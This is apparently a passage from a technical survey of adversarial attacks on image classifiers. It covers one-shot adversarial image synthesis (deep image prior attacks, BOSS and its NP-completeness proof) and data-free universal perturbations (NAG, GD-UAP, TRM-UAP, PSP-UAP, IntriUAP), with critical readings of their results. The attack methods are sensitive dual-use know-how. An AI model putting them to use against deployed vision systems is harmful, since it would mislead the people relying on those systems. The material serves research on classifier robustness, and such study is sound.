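*IMAGINE*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, gets the missing knowledge about objects from a pretrained classifier. The method has no generator. It adjusts random pixels until the classifier gives the new picture the same label as the reference image. At four layers of the classifier, the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel must also match the reference's. These statistics don't record positions, so an ostrich can appear in a different place or pose than in the reference. After 2,000 steps, the method adds a patch discriminator for another 2,000 steps to improve fine detail.

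Workers judged IMAGINE's images more realistic than SinGAN's in 70.5% of comparisons for objects and 64.5% for scenes. With only the three shallower layers, objects blended into the background, much as they sometimes do in SinGAN's images. This suggests that the deepest layer helps keep the objects' shapes intact.

Like a white-box one-shot attack, IMAGINE uses a reference image and the gradients of a frozen classifier. It uses them to generate a different image with the same label, whereas an attack alters the reference image slightly to change the label the classifier assigns.

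### The deep image prior

A convolutional network can produce natural-looking images before it has learned from any data. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, demonstrated this by giving an untrained network $f_\theta$ a fixed input of random noise $z$ and adjusting its weights $\theta$ to reproduce a single image $x_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \|f_\theta(z) - x_0\|^2$$

The network has about two million weights, enough to fit almost any image eventually, including pure noise. But when Ulyanov and colleagues tested it on a natural photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise, it fitted the first two much faster than the others.

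A network trained to reproduce a damaged image can repair it if training stops early. In one example, the image was a cartoon with visible compression artefacts. After 2,400 steps the network had recovered most of the picture without the artefacts, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced them too.

Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, review a mathematical explanation. In a very wide network, gradient descent behaves almost as if the network were linear in its weights. One can then split the remaining error into patterns, each of which shrinks by a constant factor at every step:

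$$e_i(t) = (1 - \eta \sigma_i^2)^t \, e_i(0)$$

Here $e_i(t)$ is the error in pattern $i$ after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the weights affect that pattern. For one simple convolutional generator, the patterns are approximately waves, and $\sigma_i^2$ falls geometrically from the coarsest wave to the finest.

Suppose $\eta\sigma_i^2$ is 0.1 for a coarse pattern and 0.001 for a fine one. After 50 steps, the network has removed 99.5% of the coarse error but only 5% of the fine error. After 5,000 steps, it has removed more than 99% of both. Stopping early therefore leaves out fine detail, which includes most noise but also some real texture.

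The theory is only an approximation for networks of ordinary width, and it doesn't give one stopping point that works for every image. In a denoising test on four cat photographs with the same starting weights, each photograph reached its best quality after a different number of steps.

### Adding a classifier loss

Attacks that change pixels directly tend to produce fine speckle, which even slight processing of the image can remove. An untrained network fits such patterns last, so Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, used one to make the adversarial image. They added a classifier loss to the reconstruction loss:

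$$\min_\theta \; J\big(G_\theta(N),\, t\big) + \lambda\, \|G_\theta(N) - x\|_2^2$$

$G_\theta$ is the untrained network, $N$ is its fixed noise input, $x$ is the reference image, and $J$ is low when the target classifier outputs the chosen label $t$. The weight $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ brings the two terms to a similar size. The network rebuilds the whole image from noise, so the search doesn't start at the original image, as it does in FGSM and similar attacks.

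Gittings and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. The table shows how often VGG-19 gave any wrong label after slight changes to the adversarial images. DeepFool, an existing attack, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | Unchanged | Rotated up to 0.1° | Rotated up to 0.5° | JPEG, quality 80 | Minutes per image |
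|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 100% | 97% | 45% | 63% | 4.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 37% | 5% | 7% | 1.87 |
| DeepFool | 98% | 87% | 37% | 57% | 0.02 |
| Iterative FGSM, small changes | 100% | 53% | 7% | 11% | 0.10 |
| Iterative FGSM, large changes | 100% | 99% | 76% | 99% | 0.02 |

The rotations are tiny. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a turn of 0.1 degrees moves a corner by about a quarter of a pixel. The test therefore mainly measures whether the attack survives resampling, in which software recalculates every pixel from its neighbours. It provides little evidence of whether the attack would work on photographs taken from different angles.

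The deep image prior was much more robust than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but its changes were easier to see. Gittings and colleagues showed workers an original photograph with two adversarial versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The deep image prior's changes were more visible than the Carlini-Wagner attack's in 78% of responses and less visible in 17%. Compared with DeepFool, the figures were 59% and 4%. Gittings and colleagues suggest that people may notice the fine detail lost in the reconstruction. If so, the loss of detail that makes the attack robust also makes it easier to see.

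The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the network from the effect of larger changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images are probably fragile. FGSM with large changes, which uses no generator, was more robust than the deep image prior in every VGG-19 test, although workers found its changes more visible in 76% of responses. DeepFool came fairly close to the deep image prior in robustness and was about 200 times faster, but its task was easier because any wrong label counted as a success. A fairer test would compare targeted attacks whose changes are equally visible.

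The same network can also make a sticker that covers only part of an image. For this, Gittings and colleagues dropped the reconstruction loss and optimised the sticker on 999 photographs so that it would work on many images. The sticker performed about as well as an earlier sticker attack, but the method is no longer one-shot synthesis. *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) instead uses the deep image prior to reconstruct images and protect a classifier.

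### How BOSS works

BOSS stands for Bidirectional One-Shot Synthesis. The attacker sets one limit on the classifier's input and another on its output:

$$d(x, x_d) \le \delta_s, \qquad D\big(p(x),\, p_d\big) \le \delta_c$$

The new image $x$ must be close to the reference image $x_d$, and the classifier's probabilities $p(x)$ must be close to a list $p_d$ that the attacker chooses. Alkhouri and colleagues measure the distance between the images as 1 minus the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. They measure the distance between the probability lists with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists and at most 1.

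The image comes from a generator $g_\phi$ whose input is a fixed vector $z$ of 100 random numbers. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights $\phi$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_g\big(g_\phi(z),\, x_d\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_h\big(p(g_\phi(z)),\, p_d\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_g$ is the mean squared difference between the two images, and $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the cross-entropy between the two lists of probabilities. The attack then runs as a loop:

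1. Generate an image and measure its two distances.
2. Stop if both are within their limits, or if the attack has reached its maximum number of steps.
3. Otherwise, update the generator's weights and $\lambda$, then return to step 1.

The classifier's weights stay fixed. Alkhouri and colleagues build a small training set from 80 copies of $z$, but identical copies add no information.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the output matters compared with the similarity of the images. Its update depends on the current output distance $D$:

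$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \lambda^0\, \frac{\delta_c}{D}\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\delta_c}{D} - 1\right)\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.003, its initial value $\lambda^0$ is 0.001, and the limit $\delta_c$ is 0.2. If $D$ is 0.8, the output is still too far from its target. The ratio $\delta_c/D$ is 0.25, so $\lambda$ rises by $0.001 \times 0.25 = 0.00025$ to 0.00325. If $D$ is 0.1, the output is within the limit. The ratio is 2, so $\lambda$ falls by $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$ to 0.001, and similarity counts for more in the next steps.

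Counterintuitively, the weight rises most slowly when the output is furthest from its target. At $D = 0.25$ the increase would be 0.0008, more than three times the increase at $D = 0.8$. The weight also falls faster than it rises, because the ratio is above 1 whenever the output has met its limit.

### Three kinds of output

The attacker chooses the attack's purpose by choosing $p_d$:

- The targeted form, BOSS-T, gives the target label a probability of 1 and every other label 0.
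- The confidence-reduction form, BOSS-C, keeps the correct label on top but lowers its probability. With ten classes and a desired confidence of 0.6, each of the other nine gets about 0.044.
- The boundary form, BOSS-B, gives two labels 0.5 each, which places the image between two classes.

BOSS-C lowers a classifier's confidence while keeping its label correct, so its images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are useful against a system that rejects answers below a certain confidence. On MNIST, BOSS-C lowered a classifier's average confidence from 99.1% to 66.7% and left its accuracy at 98.1%. NewtonFool, an existing attack, lowered confidence to 67.9% but also reduced accuracy to 75.5%. NewtonFool's images were closer to the originals, with an average SSIM of 0.97 compared with 0.88 for BOSS-C. The average confidence on BOSS-C's images stayed above the 60% target because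 the loop can stop as soon as the output is within its tolerance.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Alkhouri and colleagues compared BOSS-T with two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and with the elastic-net attack, which is similar but penalises a mixture of norms. For each image, they targeted every wrong label in turn. In the table, $\kappa$ is the Carlini-Wagner attack's logit margin.

| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 change | Average L-infinity change | Confidence in target | Seconds per image |
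|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS-T | 100% | 1.16 | 0.105 | 98.8% | 16.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, $\kappa = 0$ | 99.55% | 0.42 | 0.052 | 43.7% | 97.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, $\kappa = 10$ | 95.24% | 0.78 | 0.091 | 99.6% | 95.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, $\kappa = 0$ | 99.55% | 1.08 | 0.119 | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, $\kappa = 10$ | 96.82% | 1.91 | 0.168 | 99.7% | 0.89 |
| Elastic net | 100% | 0.44 | 0.089 | 39.5% | 142.0 |

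BOSS-T succeeded every time and was about six times faster than the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, but its changes were 2.8 times as large as the L2 attack's with $\kappa = 0$. With $\kappa = 10$, the L2 attack made smaller changes than BOSS-T and reached slightly higher confidence, but it failed more often. The table contradicts the paper's conclusion that BOSS generates the examples with the highest confidence.

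The L-infinity attack with $\kappa = 0$ is the stronger rival to BOSS-T. It was 95 times faster and made slightly smaller L2 changes. BOSS-T's main advantage over it is confidence. The difference in success rate may be negligible, because rates of 99.55% and 95.24% are consistent with a test of 441 attempts (nine targets for each of 49 images), in which case 99.55% means only two failures.

The times are a rough guide at best. Two versions of the same attack differ in time by a factor of more than 500, which suggests that implementation and settings matter greatly. BOSS-T took 21 to 22 seconds with two other loss functions and gave almost the same results.

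The results for larger images are only individual examples. VGG-16 classified one BOSS-T image of an eagle as a goldfinch with 98% confidence, but the image's SSIM was 0.82, compared with an average of 0.98 on CIFAR-10.

### Was BOSS the first?

Gittings and colleagues fitted an untrained generator to one image, using a fixed noise input, a similarity loss and a classifier loss. Two years later, Alkhouri and colleagues did much the same with BOSS. They write that BOSS is the first method to combine one-shot learning with the synthesis of adversarial examples, but they don't cite the earlier work.

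BOSS adds control over the whole list of output probabilities, explicit limits for stopping, a weight that adapts during the attack, and a proof about how hard the problem is. Like BOSS, FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need no training set, so working from a single reference image isn't new in itself. Alkhouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles these attacks more than it resembles a GAN.

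It is also unclear how much the generator contributes, because the BOSS experiments don't compare it with changing pixels directly to minimise the same loss. If the generator is convolutional, it may tend to produce natural textures, as the deep image prior does, but Alkhouri and colleagues don't test this.

### Turning a graph into a classifier

BOSS sometimes stops without finding a solution, and probably no method can be both fast and successful in every case. Alkhouri and colleagues prove that the BOSS problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast method for solving the problem would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for NP-complete problems.

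The proof starts from CLIQUE, a problem known to be NP-complete. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a clique is a group of points all joined to one another. CLIQUE asks whether a given graph has a clique of $k$ points. Alkhouri and colleagues show how to turn any instance of CLIQUE into a BOSS problem that has a solution exactly when the clique exists.

Take $k = 4$. The "image" has one pixel $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each point in the graph, and the reference image is all zeros. The similarity limit is $\delta_s = k/n$ for $n$ points, measured as mean squared error, which means that the squares of the pixels may add up to at most 4. The classifier has one hidden layer, with a small number $\varepsilon = 0.1$ built into its units:

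- For each point $i$, one unit outputs $\max(0,\, x_i - 0.9)$.
- For each edge between points $i$ and $j$, one unit outputs $\max(0,\, x_i + x_j - 1.9)$.

The first logit is the sum of all the point units, and the second is the sum of all the edge units.

If the graph has a clique of four points, the attacker can set the four matching pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. The squares add up to 4, so the image meets the similarity limit. The four point units and the six edge units between them each output 0.1, so the logits are 0.4 and 0.6. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.55, which are exactly the target probabilities in the BOSS problem, with $\delta_c = 0$.

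The proof must also show that no image works if the graph has no such clique. The squares of five pixels above 0.9 would sum to more than $5 \times 0.81 = 4.05$, so at most four pixels can exceed 0.9. Four points that don't form a clique have at most five edges between them, so the second logit stays below 0.6. Alkhouri and colleagues conclude that the image misses the target.

### The missing step

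That conclusion doesn't follow immediately, because the softmax probabilities determine only the difference between the logits. Logits of 0.3 and 0.5 give the same probabilities as 0.4 and 0.6. One still has to show that an image can't reach a difference of 0.2 in some other way.

The difference is

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \max(0,\, x_i + x_j - 1.9) \;-\; \sum_{\text{points } i} \max(0,\, x_i - 0.9)$$

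At most four pixels exceed 0.9. No pixel can be larger than 1, so an edge unit is active only if both of its pixels exceed 0.9. As long as the set of pixels above 0.9 stays the same, each point unit is linear and each edge unit is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. Subtracting a linear function from a convex one leaves a convex function, so $\Delta$ is convex in these pixels.

A convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner. Here every pixel in the set lies between 0.9 and 1, and at a corner each is exactly 0.9 or exactly 1. An edge unit outputs 0.1 if both of its pixels are 1, and otherwise 0. If $t$ pixels are 1 and the graph has $e$ edges between their points, then

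$$\Delta = 0.1\,(e - t)$$

Four points in a clique have six edges and give 0.2. Four points with only five edges give 0.1, a triangle gives 0, and smaller groups give at most 0. The difference can therefore reach 0.2 only if the graph has a clique of four points. Without one, the second probability can't exceed 52.5%, which is below the required 55.0%.

The same argument works for larger $k$. The largest possible difference with $t$ points is $\varepsilon\, t(t-3)/2$, and for $k \ge 4$ only a full clique of $k$ points reaches the value at $t = k$. Excluding $k + 1$ active pixels requires a small enough $\varepsilon$, at most about 0.106 for $k = 4$. Alkhouri and colleagues exclude $k = 3$ because the required difference is 0, which the all-zero image already achieves.

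The claim that BOSS belongs to NP also needs more care. Alkhouri and colleagues say that a computer can easily check a proposed image, but pixels are real numbers, and writing one down exactly could take any number of digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) raises this difficulty for the related problem of whether some valid input to a network gives a valid output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing bound on the number of digits for piecewise-linear networks, but the result doesn't carry over directly to BOSS, which also involves softmax and squared distances. The CLIQUE argument for NP-hardness doesn't depend on this bound.

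### Why hard problems still have easy cases

NP-hardness applies to methods that must solve every case. The proof relies on an artificial classifier, an all-zero reference image and an exact list of probabilities. Every hidden unit is off at that image, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to search in. Classifiers trained on photographs usually provide useful gradients.

Practical attacks also have looser requirements. A targeted attack succeeds if the target label has the highest probability, and many different images near the original may achieve this. If the first attempt fails, the attacker may also be able to try another image or target. The success rates on CIFAR-10 show that such attacks are often easy against undefended classifiers, even though the general problem is hard.

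*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking classifiers built from units like those in the CLIQUE construction is NP-hard, but that training them to be robust is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, even for a single example. Problems at that level are probably harder. The defender has to find weights for which no image fools the classifier, and checking even one set of weights means solving the attacker's problem of finding such an image. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry is one reason attacks so often defeat classifiers that were supposed to be robust.

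### How one-shot synthesis differs from GAN training

BOSS and the attack by Gittings and colleagues both use a generator, but neither is a GAN because they have no discriminator. Instead, they keep the result plausible by comparing it with the reference image, which works only because the result is meant to look like that image. A GAN can produce a new handwritten 3 that resembles no particular original, while one-shot synthesis reproduces the 3 it was given with small changes.

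The attacker fits the generator to a single fixed input, so it does not learn a distribution of images, and there is no reason to expect a different input to produce anything useful. In effect, the generator stores one image indirectly, and the attacker can discard the generator after producing that image.

Both attacks need the target classifier's gradients at every step. An attacker with only black-box access would have to rely on transfer, which the BOSS experiments don't test. White-box access also partly explains why the attacks need so little data, because the classifier's weights already contain much of what it learned from its training images.

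The other drawback is that every image needs a new optimisation. BOSS takes 16.6 seconds per image, so attacking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once would take about 46 hours. The deep image prior would need about 75 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. If an AdvGAN-style generator took an hour to train, it would take less total time than BOSS after about 220 images. One-shot synthesis therefore makes most sense for an attacker who has the classifier's weights, wants to alter only a few images and has no others to train on.

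## Fooling perturbations made without any images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to almost any picture. An attacker can compute it before knowing which pictures it will alter, whereas one-shot synthesis starts from the picture under attack. Researchers first learned these patterns from thousands of photographs and later found ways to compute them from a classifier's weights alone.

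### Universal perturbations and the fooling rate

If a classifier gives image $x$ the label $f(x)$, a universal perturbation $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \;\text{ for most images } x, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Most of the experiments below attack ImageNet classifiers with $\varepsilon$ set to 10 of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers usually measure the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

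The fooling rate measures how often a perturbation changes the classifier's label, whether or not the original label was correct. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky and the perturbation changes its answer to "wolf", the fooling rate goes up even though the answer is now right.

Random noise also changes some labels. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) measured fooling rates of 8.4% to 12.9% for noise of up to 10 steps on six networks. They measured 8.4% for VGG-19, while Naseer and colleagues measured 23.6% at the same noise limit, so small differences between fooling rates from different papers mean little.

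### Learning many perturbations from photographs

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator that turns a latent vector of ten random numbers into a universal perturbation, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues' universal generator turns one fixed noise pattern into one perturbation. In NAG, the frozen target classifier replaces the discriminator, and the generator's last layer keeps every pixel of the perturbation within the limit.

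Let $c$ be the target's label for a clean photograph, and $q'_c$ the probability it still gives that label after the attacker adds the perturbation. The fooling loss is

$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c)$$

It is 2.3 when the target still gives the old label a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when that probability has fallen to 10%.

Nothing in this loss rewards the generator for using its latent vector. A generator that ignores the vector and always outputs its strongest pattern can do as well as any other. A GAN's discriminator can learn to reject output that lacks the variety of the real images, but NAG has no examples of good perturbations, so the variety has to come from a separate loss. During training, each photograph $x_n$ receives two different perturbations, $\delta_n$ and $\delta'_n$, and the diversity loss rewards differences between the target's two lists of probabilities:

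$$L_d = -\sum_n d\big(F(x_n + \delta_n),\, F(x_n + \delta'_n)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, and the generator minimises $L_f + \lambda L_d$.

More variety weakens the attack. On ResNet-50, a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave a fooling rate of 89.0%, and 253 of the 1,000 labels made up 95% of the target's predictions. A weight of 10 raised that count to 348 labels but lowered the fooling rate to 76.3%. Both the loss and the label count depend on the target's output, so two patterns that look different but cause the same mistakes count as duplicates.

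NAG also needs many photographs. Against ResNet-152, its fooling rate was 61.5% with 1,000 training images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. The average rate on three other networks rose from 39.5% to 67.5%.

### Using activations instead of images

Without photographs, an attacker has no labels to change. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, instead gave the network the perturbation as its only input and adjusted the pixels to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible:

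$$L = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(\delta)$$

$\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the average activation in layer $i$, and $K$ is the number of layers. The attack begins with random pixels, follows the gradient and clips the result to the limit after each step.

Multiplying the activations keeps the attack from concentrating on layers that already respond strongly. If two layers have average activations of 1 and 100, adding 1 to the first doubles the product, while adding 1 to the second raises it by only 1%. Both changes would increase a sum by the same amount.

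The method's successor, GD-UAP, which Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu introduced, replaces each average with the L2 norm of the layer's activations:

$$L = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \|l_i(\delta)\|_2$$

It also halves the whole pattern whenever most of its pixels have reached the limit and stopped changing, so that gradient updates can change them again.

The loss is based on the idea that a pattern that strongly activates the network on its own will also disturb its response to photographs. This would follow if the network were linear, because its response to a photograph with the pattern added would be the sum of its responses to each. Mopuri and colleagues found that the responses don't add up this way in VGG-16, but that the strength of the response to the pattern alone was strongly correlated with the disturbance the pattern caused in photographs. Increasing the first therefore tends to increase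 the second, even though the optimisation uses no photographs.

The disturbance also grows from layer to layer. At the input to VGG-16's final layer, a pattern made without images changed the features by 87% of their original size, while random noise changed them by 0.06%.

Real photographs have brightness values from 0 to 255, but a pattern alone has values only from −10 to 10. GD-UAP can correct for this by adding the pattern to random noise with the average brightness and range of real photographs. Across six networks, this raised the average fooling rate from 57.6% to 69.2%. Using real training photographs with the same loss raised it to 81.3%.

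The noise is useful only with a suitable loss. When it used such noise instead of photographs, the original algorithm for universal perturbations, which searches directly for label changes, reached a fooling rate of 10.6% on GoogLeNet, compared with 71.4% for GD-UAP. Because its loss does not use labels, GD-UAP also worked on networks that estimate depth or divide a picture into regions.

GD-UAP isn't strictly data-free, however. To decide when to stop, Mopuri and colleagues measured the fooling rate on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset. These photographs don't affect the gradient, but the attacker still needs them.

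### Images recovered from the classifier

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, made their own training images, which they call class impressions, from the target classifier:

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them to increase the logit of a chosen class.
2. Stop when the classifier's confidence in that class reaches a value picked at random between 55% and 99%, so that some impressions are easier to recognise than others.
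3. Make ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
4. Train a generator on these 10,000 images with NAG's fooling and diversity losses.

The first step uses the logit because the softmax probability can rise simply because the other classes' logits fall, which gives poor images. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes during the optimisation make the impressions more robust.

The impressions contain recognisable textures and shapes but don't look like photographs. They don't have to, because the fooling loss requires only images that the classifier labels confidently.

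Of these methods, this is the closest to a data-free GAN. Its generator starts from a latent vector, and the method has a full set of training images, none of which came from a camera. But it has no discriminator, and its generator outputs perturbations rather than images.

A comparison with NAG gives a rough estimate of the benefit of real photographs, since both methods use 10,000 images, the same two losses and similar generators. The white-box fooling rate averaged 88.3% with photographs and 77.0% with impressions across six networks. The difference was under 2 percentage points for VGG-F, a small network, but more than 26 for ResNet-152.

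Mopuri and colleagues also made impressions that three networks all recognised, then trained a generator against all three. The generator's perturbations fooled three other networks 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% to 61.5% for generators trained against one network.

Most of the computation goes into the 10,000 separate optimisations, and their number grows with the number of classes. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) also trains a perturbation generator on images recovered from a classifier, for smaller datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

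### Why most images get the same label

An untargeted universal perturbation often makes a classifier give most images the same label, even though it isn't designed to produce a particular label. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) made a pattern that changed VGG-16's label for 97.4% of test images. With this pattern added, the network labelled 90.1% of all the images "brain coral".

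The paper that introduced universal perturbations suggested that such dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If so, random changes should often lead to them too. But when Zhang and colleagues added random noise that changed 42.7% of the labels, only 0.1% of the images became "brain coral", as expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The dominant label also changed with the class of photographs they used to make the pattern.

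They propose instead that the network responds mainly to the pattern and that the photograph acts as background. The logits for the pattern alone closely matched the average logits for photographs with the pattern added. In VGG-16's early layers, the response to an altered photograph resembled the response to the original, but in the deeper layers it more closely resembled the response to the pattern.

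This would also help explain why Fast Feature Fool works, since a pattern that dominates the network's response can be optimised without images. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a similar earlier finding that images behave like noise to the perturbation.

Dominance is only part of the explanation. If it were all that mattered, the best attack would maximise the similarity between the network's responses to the pattern and to the altered photograph. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, it worked less well on four of five networks than moving the response to the altered photograph away from the response to the original. In a later test, VGG-16 labelled one pattern "obelisk" on its own, but adding that pattern to photographs most often changed their label to "brass".

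Some photographs consistently keep their labels when perturbed. One perturbation for VGG-16 left the labels of 1,282 out of 50,000 photographs unchanged, and a perturbation from a separate run also failed to change 1,028 of those labels. These photographs tend to contain strong edges or repeated patterns.

### Artificial images

If photographs serve mainly as background, artificial ones might do. Zhang and colleagues used "jigsaw" images, which consist of smooth regions of varying size. They adjusted the pattern to minimise the cosine similarity between the logits for the clean and altered images:

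$$L = \frac{Z(x) \cdot Z(x+\delta)}{\|Z(x)\|_2 \, \|Z(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

The loss doesn't need labels, so it can be used with jigsaw images, which have none. The average fooling rate over five ImageNet networks was 84.1% with jigsaw images and 67.9% with Gaussian noise. Varying the size of the jigsaw regions helped, since the rate was 79.4% when the size was fixed.

Zhang and colleagues point out that 84.1% is slightly better than the original algorithm achieved with real photographs. But that algorithm is a weak baseline. Their own loss reached 94.2% with real photographs, about 10 points higher than without data. A few photographs were enough to make up some of that difference. On VGG-16, the method reached 89.5% with jigsaws, 93.5% with 32 heavily augmented photographs and 96.0% with 64.

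The same technique can also protect pictures. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computes a universal pattern from noise or jigsaw images that stops AI tools from editing a picture as intended.

### TRM-UAP

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, returned to the network's activations. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so GD-UAP's loss gets no gradient from a value slightly below zero. TRM-UAP looks at the values before this step and makes the positive ones larger while shrinking the negative ones:

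$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{l'} \log \|C^{(i)}_+(\delta)\|_2 \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{l''} \log \|C^{(i)}_-(\delta)\|_2$$

$C_+$ and $C_-$ are the positive and negative outputs of a convolutional layer. A slightly negative value can now cross zero, and the first term then increases it further. In tests with patterns made on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the negative term added about 8 to 18 percentage points to the fooling rate.

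The limits $l'$ and $l''$ leave out the deeper layers, which are more specific to one network. For ResNet-152, Liu and colleagues kept only the first 30% of layers in the positive term and the first 20% in the negative one. They also trained on noise and jigsaw images that became more complex over time.

The average white-box fooling rate was 86.4%, about 2 points above Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw method. Progress since GD-UAP is harder to measure, because GD-UAP's own results differ between papers by more than many of the improvements these papers report. Liu and colleagues ran GD-UAP in their own software and got a rate of 90.0% on VGG-16, compared with 63.1% in the original paper, and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, compared with 71.4%.

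### Using the perturbation as its own training data

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a network classifies different parts of a universal perturbation as different objects. DenseNet-121 classified one whole pattern as a safe, but cropped regions of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine.

The PSP-UAP method therefore uses the unfinished pattern as a source of training images. At each step, it adds the current pattern to random noise, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these images and updates the pattern to increase the network's activations on them.

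Attacks on individual photographs often use such transformations to improve transfer. The transformations made GD-UAP and TRM-UAP worse when applied to plain noise but helped when applied to crops of the pattern, which supports the idea that the crops contain something closer to real image content.

Lee and colleagues also give more weight to pictures whose classification changes least under the current pattern. In their printed loss, however, the weight is inside a logarithm, so a constant weight only adds a constant to the loss and doesn't affect the gradient. The weighting helped in their experiments, so their software may apply it differently.

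The table compares PSP-UAP with SGA-UAP, a strong method that uses ImageNet photographs. Both have a limit of 10 steps. The white-box columns give the fooling rate on the network used to make the pattern, and the transfer columns give the average rate on the other four.

| Network used to make the pattern | White-box, with photographs | White-box, without | Transfer, with photographs | Transfer, without |
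|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.4% | 91.8% | 53.2% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19 | 97.7% | 94.7% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 94.0% | 85.7% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 92.1% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| Average | 95.9% | 90.0% | 63.9% | 70.4% |

Photographs still help against a known network, but PSP-UAP transfers better from four of the five networks. That advantage may come from its transformations rather than from the lack of photographs. AT-UAP allows a closer comparison because it has versions with and without photographs. Removing the photographs lowered its average white-box rate from 94.9% to 88.0%, but its average transfer rate only from 60.4% to 59.3%.

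The transfer rates behind these averages also vary widely. PSP-UAP's pattern for VGG-16 fooled the very similar VGG-19 92.6% of the time and AlexNet 50.4% of the time. All these networks are convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the test doesn't show how well the patterns would transfer to a vision transformer or to a network trained on other images. PSP-UAP computes its patterns without photographs, but Lee and colleagues used ImageNet training images to choose its settings.

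### Finding the directions a network amplifies

*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) introduced IntriUAP, which starts from the network's linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. Suppose a layer turns the input $(a, b)$ into $(10a,\, 0.1b)$. A perturbation of length 1 in the first direction comes out with length 10, and one of the same length in the second comes out with length 0.1. The direction that a matrix stretches most is the right singular vector with the largest singular value, which can be calculated from the weights without any images.

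The theory behind IntriUAP covers networks whose non-linear steps never increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU meets this condition, and the class includes VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet. In these networks, only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation, so IntriUAP tries to align the perturbation with the direction each linear layer amplifies most. A single perturbation usually can't align perfectly with every layer's direction, so the result is a compromise between layers.

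IntriUAP can also work with access to only part of the target. When Yan and Tian limited it to half of the linear layers, its success rate fell by only 4%. This could matter if a company builds a classifier on a public network and keeps its own layers secret, though the attacker must still know the weights of the layers the attack uses.

### Is a generator needed?

NAG and the class-impression method train generators, while Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP, TRM-UAP, PSP-UAP and Zhang and colleagues' method directly adjust the pixels of a single pattern. The results favour the direct approach. Without photographs, Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw method averaged 84.1% over five networks, compared with 73.9% for the class-impression generator. The two were tested on the same networks, except that the generator was tested on CaffeNet instead of the similar AlexNet.

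Direct optimisation also did better when photographs were available. With 32 photographs, it fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 93.5% of the time. NAG, which trains a generator, used 10,000 photographs and reached 77.6% and 83.8% respectively. The methods use different losses, so the generator may not explain the whole gap. But direct optimisation took about a minute on one graphics card and doesn't require training a second network.

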